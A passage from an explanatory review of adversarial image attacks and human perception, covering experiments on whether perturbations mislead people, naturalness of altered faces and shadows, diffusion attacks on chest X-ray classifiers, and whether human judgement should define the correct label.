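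Nearly 400 people took part in each of three such experiments. Across changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps, they chose the copy that the networks favoured an average of about 54% of the time in one experiment and 56% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. When the change was only two steps, people in the omelette-style experiment chose that copy 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the images chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time.

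If the alteration decided the answer in 4% of trials and people guessed in the rest, the rate would be 52%, since $0.04+0.96\times0.5=0.52$. The same calculation gives 71% for the network. The alteration may instead have slightly influenced many trials, but either way its effect on people was real and very small.

Participants who show this bias still perceive the images correctly. When they say that one omelette looks more like a cat, they know that both pictures show an omelette, but the question gives them no way to say so. Even a very weak cue can decide their answer when they have no good reason to prefer either copy. When people are asked only to name a picture, the omelette itself far outweighs that cue. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when naming single images, even with changes of 16 steps, so these images are still successful adversarial examples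 by the usual test of label preservation.

Attacks on networks trained to resist small changes give quite different results. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs to change the answers of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They then showed people the altered images for 200 milliseconds and gave them nine categories to choose from. The largest changes had a straight-line distance of 30, or about 20 brightness steps per value if spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image.

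Image changes made for an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With changes made for an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers chose a new category in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

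When people call an attacked photograph of a frog a dog, these results allow two explanations. The attack may have fooled both people and the network, or there may be label drift, meaning that the picture now shows a dog and the network is right. Elsayed and colleagues settled the same question by relying on people with unlimited time, who still saw the original object in most of the images. Gaziv and colleagues showed each image for at most 800 milliseconds, so their experiment can't tell which explanation is right. It does show that pixel distance alone doesn't guarantee that people will keep the same label, which fits the finding by Bartoldson and colleagues that attacks on a very robust network also misled some people.

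### Faces, shadows and physical errors

People can also miss large errors when judging whether an image looks natural. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, had 143 people rate faces in which the eyes and mouth had been flipped vertically. These faces look grotesque upright, but most of the strangeness disappears when the whole picture is turned upside down, which is called the Thatcher effect. Whether the same edit looks natural therefore depends on the picture's orientation.

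Another 105 people rated computer-generated scenes with inconsistent lighting. In some, Fukiage mirrored the floor so that the shadows no longer matched the objects standing on it. How unnatural this looked depended on the objects' shapes. Earlier experiments had found that people often overlook serious errors in lighting, shadows and reflections, so an image can look natural even if it could not be a photograph of a real scene. An attacker who changes only the direction of a shadow may produce a physically impossible image that few viewers would question.

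Fukiage also compared the ratings with the prediction errors of 25 generative models, a rough measure of how improbable an image is under each model. The error for a single image predicted people's ratings poorly, and removing a shadow could even lower it. But the increase in error from an original to its altered copy tracked the loss of naturalness well, with a correlation of up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for lighting. Probability may therefore be useful for comparing two versions of the same picture, even though it fails as a general measure of realism.

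### Whose perception counts

Only experts can reliably judge some images. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion to reconstruct chest X-rays while adjusting the text input so that a classifier would misdiagnose them. One test used atelectasis, a condition in which part of a lung collapses. Before the attack, the most affected classifier scored an X-ray with the condition higher than one without it 79% of the time. The attack reduced this to 39%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

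A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in this test and for 73.8% in a second test that covered many diseases. The paper refers to "the clinician", which implies a single reader, and it gives percentages without the number of images. Pal and colleagues say several radiologists should repeat the assessment, and their agreement should be measured.

The figures are hard to interpret because there is no baseline for how consistently the clinician reads unaltered X-rays. Doctors do not always give the same answer when they read the same X-ray twice, and they have more chances to change an answer when they check for many diseases. The classifier in the second test covered 15. If a reader had an independent 2% chance of changing each of 15 findings, the whole reading would stay the same only $0.98^{15}$, or about 74%, of the time, even with an unaltered image. The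 73.8% could therefore reflect ordinary inconsistency, or it could mean that the attack changed the visible signs of disease in about a quarter of the images. Having the clinician reread some unaltered X-rays would help distinguish these explanations.

Ordinary people might agree that an altered picture looks like a chest X-ray, but most could not say whether it still shows a collapsed lung, so they could not replace a clinician as judges. For a photograph of a cat, a radiologist is no better a judge than anyone else. People need little training to name traffic signs or household objects, but they need more to identify a dragonfly or a rare breed of terrier.

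Researchers often use broad categories so that people don't need expertise to label the images. Elsayed and colleagues merged ImageNet's classes into six because typical people may not recognise a Chesapeake Bay retriever, and Gaziv and colleagues used nine. Li and colleagues merged 285 classes into 16 and removed photographs that contained objects from more than one category. These choices make human answers more reliable but less informative. If everyone calls an altered picture a dog, nobody has confirmed that it still shows the same breed, so a model that has to name the breed may be right to change its answer.

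People's judgments of an image also depend on how long they see it. Someone who sees a picture for 70 milliseconds can make mistakes that they would correct with another second of viewing. The right viewing time for a test depends on the situation it is meant to represent. A moderator reviewing a reported photograph can zoom in and look again, but a driver passing a road sign has only a moment, so an adversarial sign that takes ten seconds to read is illegible to drivers.

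The choice of panel can also exclude some viewers. SCOOTER and *LAION-C* both screened out people with poor colour vision, which makes sense for a controlled experiment. But a green lizard that an attack has tinted red may look ordinary to someone who has trouble telling red from green, so a finding that people can see the edit would not hold for that viewer.

Even suitable viewers under the same conditions disagree. When people have to say which of two distorted patches is closer to an original, they are consistent only about 83% of the time, according to Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They also give a figure for whether two people get the same distorted photographs wrong. The measure is

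$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For pairs of people, it is about 0.39.

If two people each get 80% of the images right, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the images by chance, and on about 80% with a $\kappa$ of 0.39. When one of them gets an image wrong, the other also does about half the time, instead of the one time in five expected by chance. Some images are therefore hard for people in general, but only one viewer makes many of the errors. Xu and colleagues found that people share fewer errors as images get harder, and that no model they tested agreed with people as well as people agree with each other.

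A panel can average out individual errors but not shared ones. A majority vote also hides real ambiguity. If 55% of people see a cat and 45% see a dog, recording "cat" as the correct label makes a model that answers "dog" look badly wrong. CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set, keeps the full range of human answers for each image. Chang Ortega and colleagues use it to score models on how well they reproduce that range. Contests that require unanimity discard such images.

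### Tasks that people define and tasks with facts

There is a good case for treating human judgement as the definition of the correct answer in everyday image recognition. Categories such as "cat" and "chair" exist because people use them, and people supplied the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A picture made from scratch has no real animal to check against, so if careful viewers with enough time all say that it shows a cat, it is hard to see what could make "cat" the wrong answer. The purpose of the system often also supports this standard. Road signs are made for drivers to read, so a car that reads one differently from every attentive driver has made a mistake.

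Elsayed and colleagues argue against including human judgement in the definition of an adversarial example. They give the example of a program that decides whether numbers are prime. People in a hurry would often get this wrong, but we would still want the program to give the correct answer. They add that if an error meant disagreeing with people, no adversarial example could fool people, because their answers would be right by definition.

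Some image tasks have a correct answer that doesn't depend on human judgment. In these cases, agreement among people is evidence about the answer, but it can be poor evidence. A lung either has collapsed or has not, and a dragonfly belongs to one species even if everyone asked names another. Most viewers might accept an edited picture of George Orwell at the 1986 World Cup final as real, even though he was not there.

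Suppose an attack on a chest X-ray fades the signs of a collapsed lung until both the classifier and the radiologist report that the lung looks normal. If the radiologist's judgment is the standard, the classifier is right and the attack has failed, even though the patient still has a collapsed lung. A test that counts only disagreements between the model and the radiologist would miss this attack, which is more dangerous than one that fools only the classifier because the radiologist misses the collapse too.

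If the task is to describe the picture, both readers were arguably correct, because the altered X-ray no longer shows a collapsed lung. Diagnosing the patient, however, requires a label from another source, such as the original X-ray or another scan. The radiologist's opinion is still needed on whether the altered image looks genuine, but it can't also establish whether the diagnosis is true.
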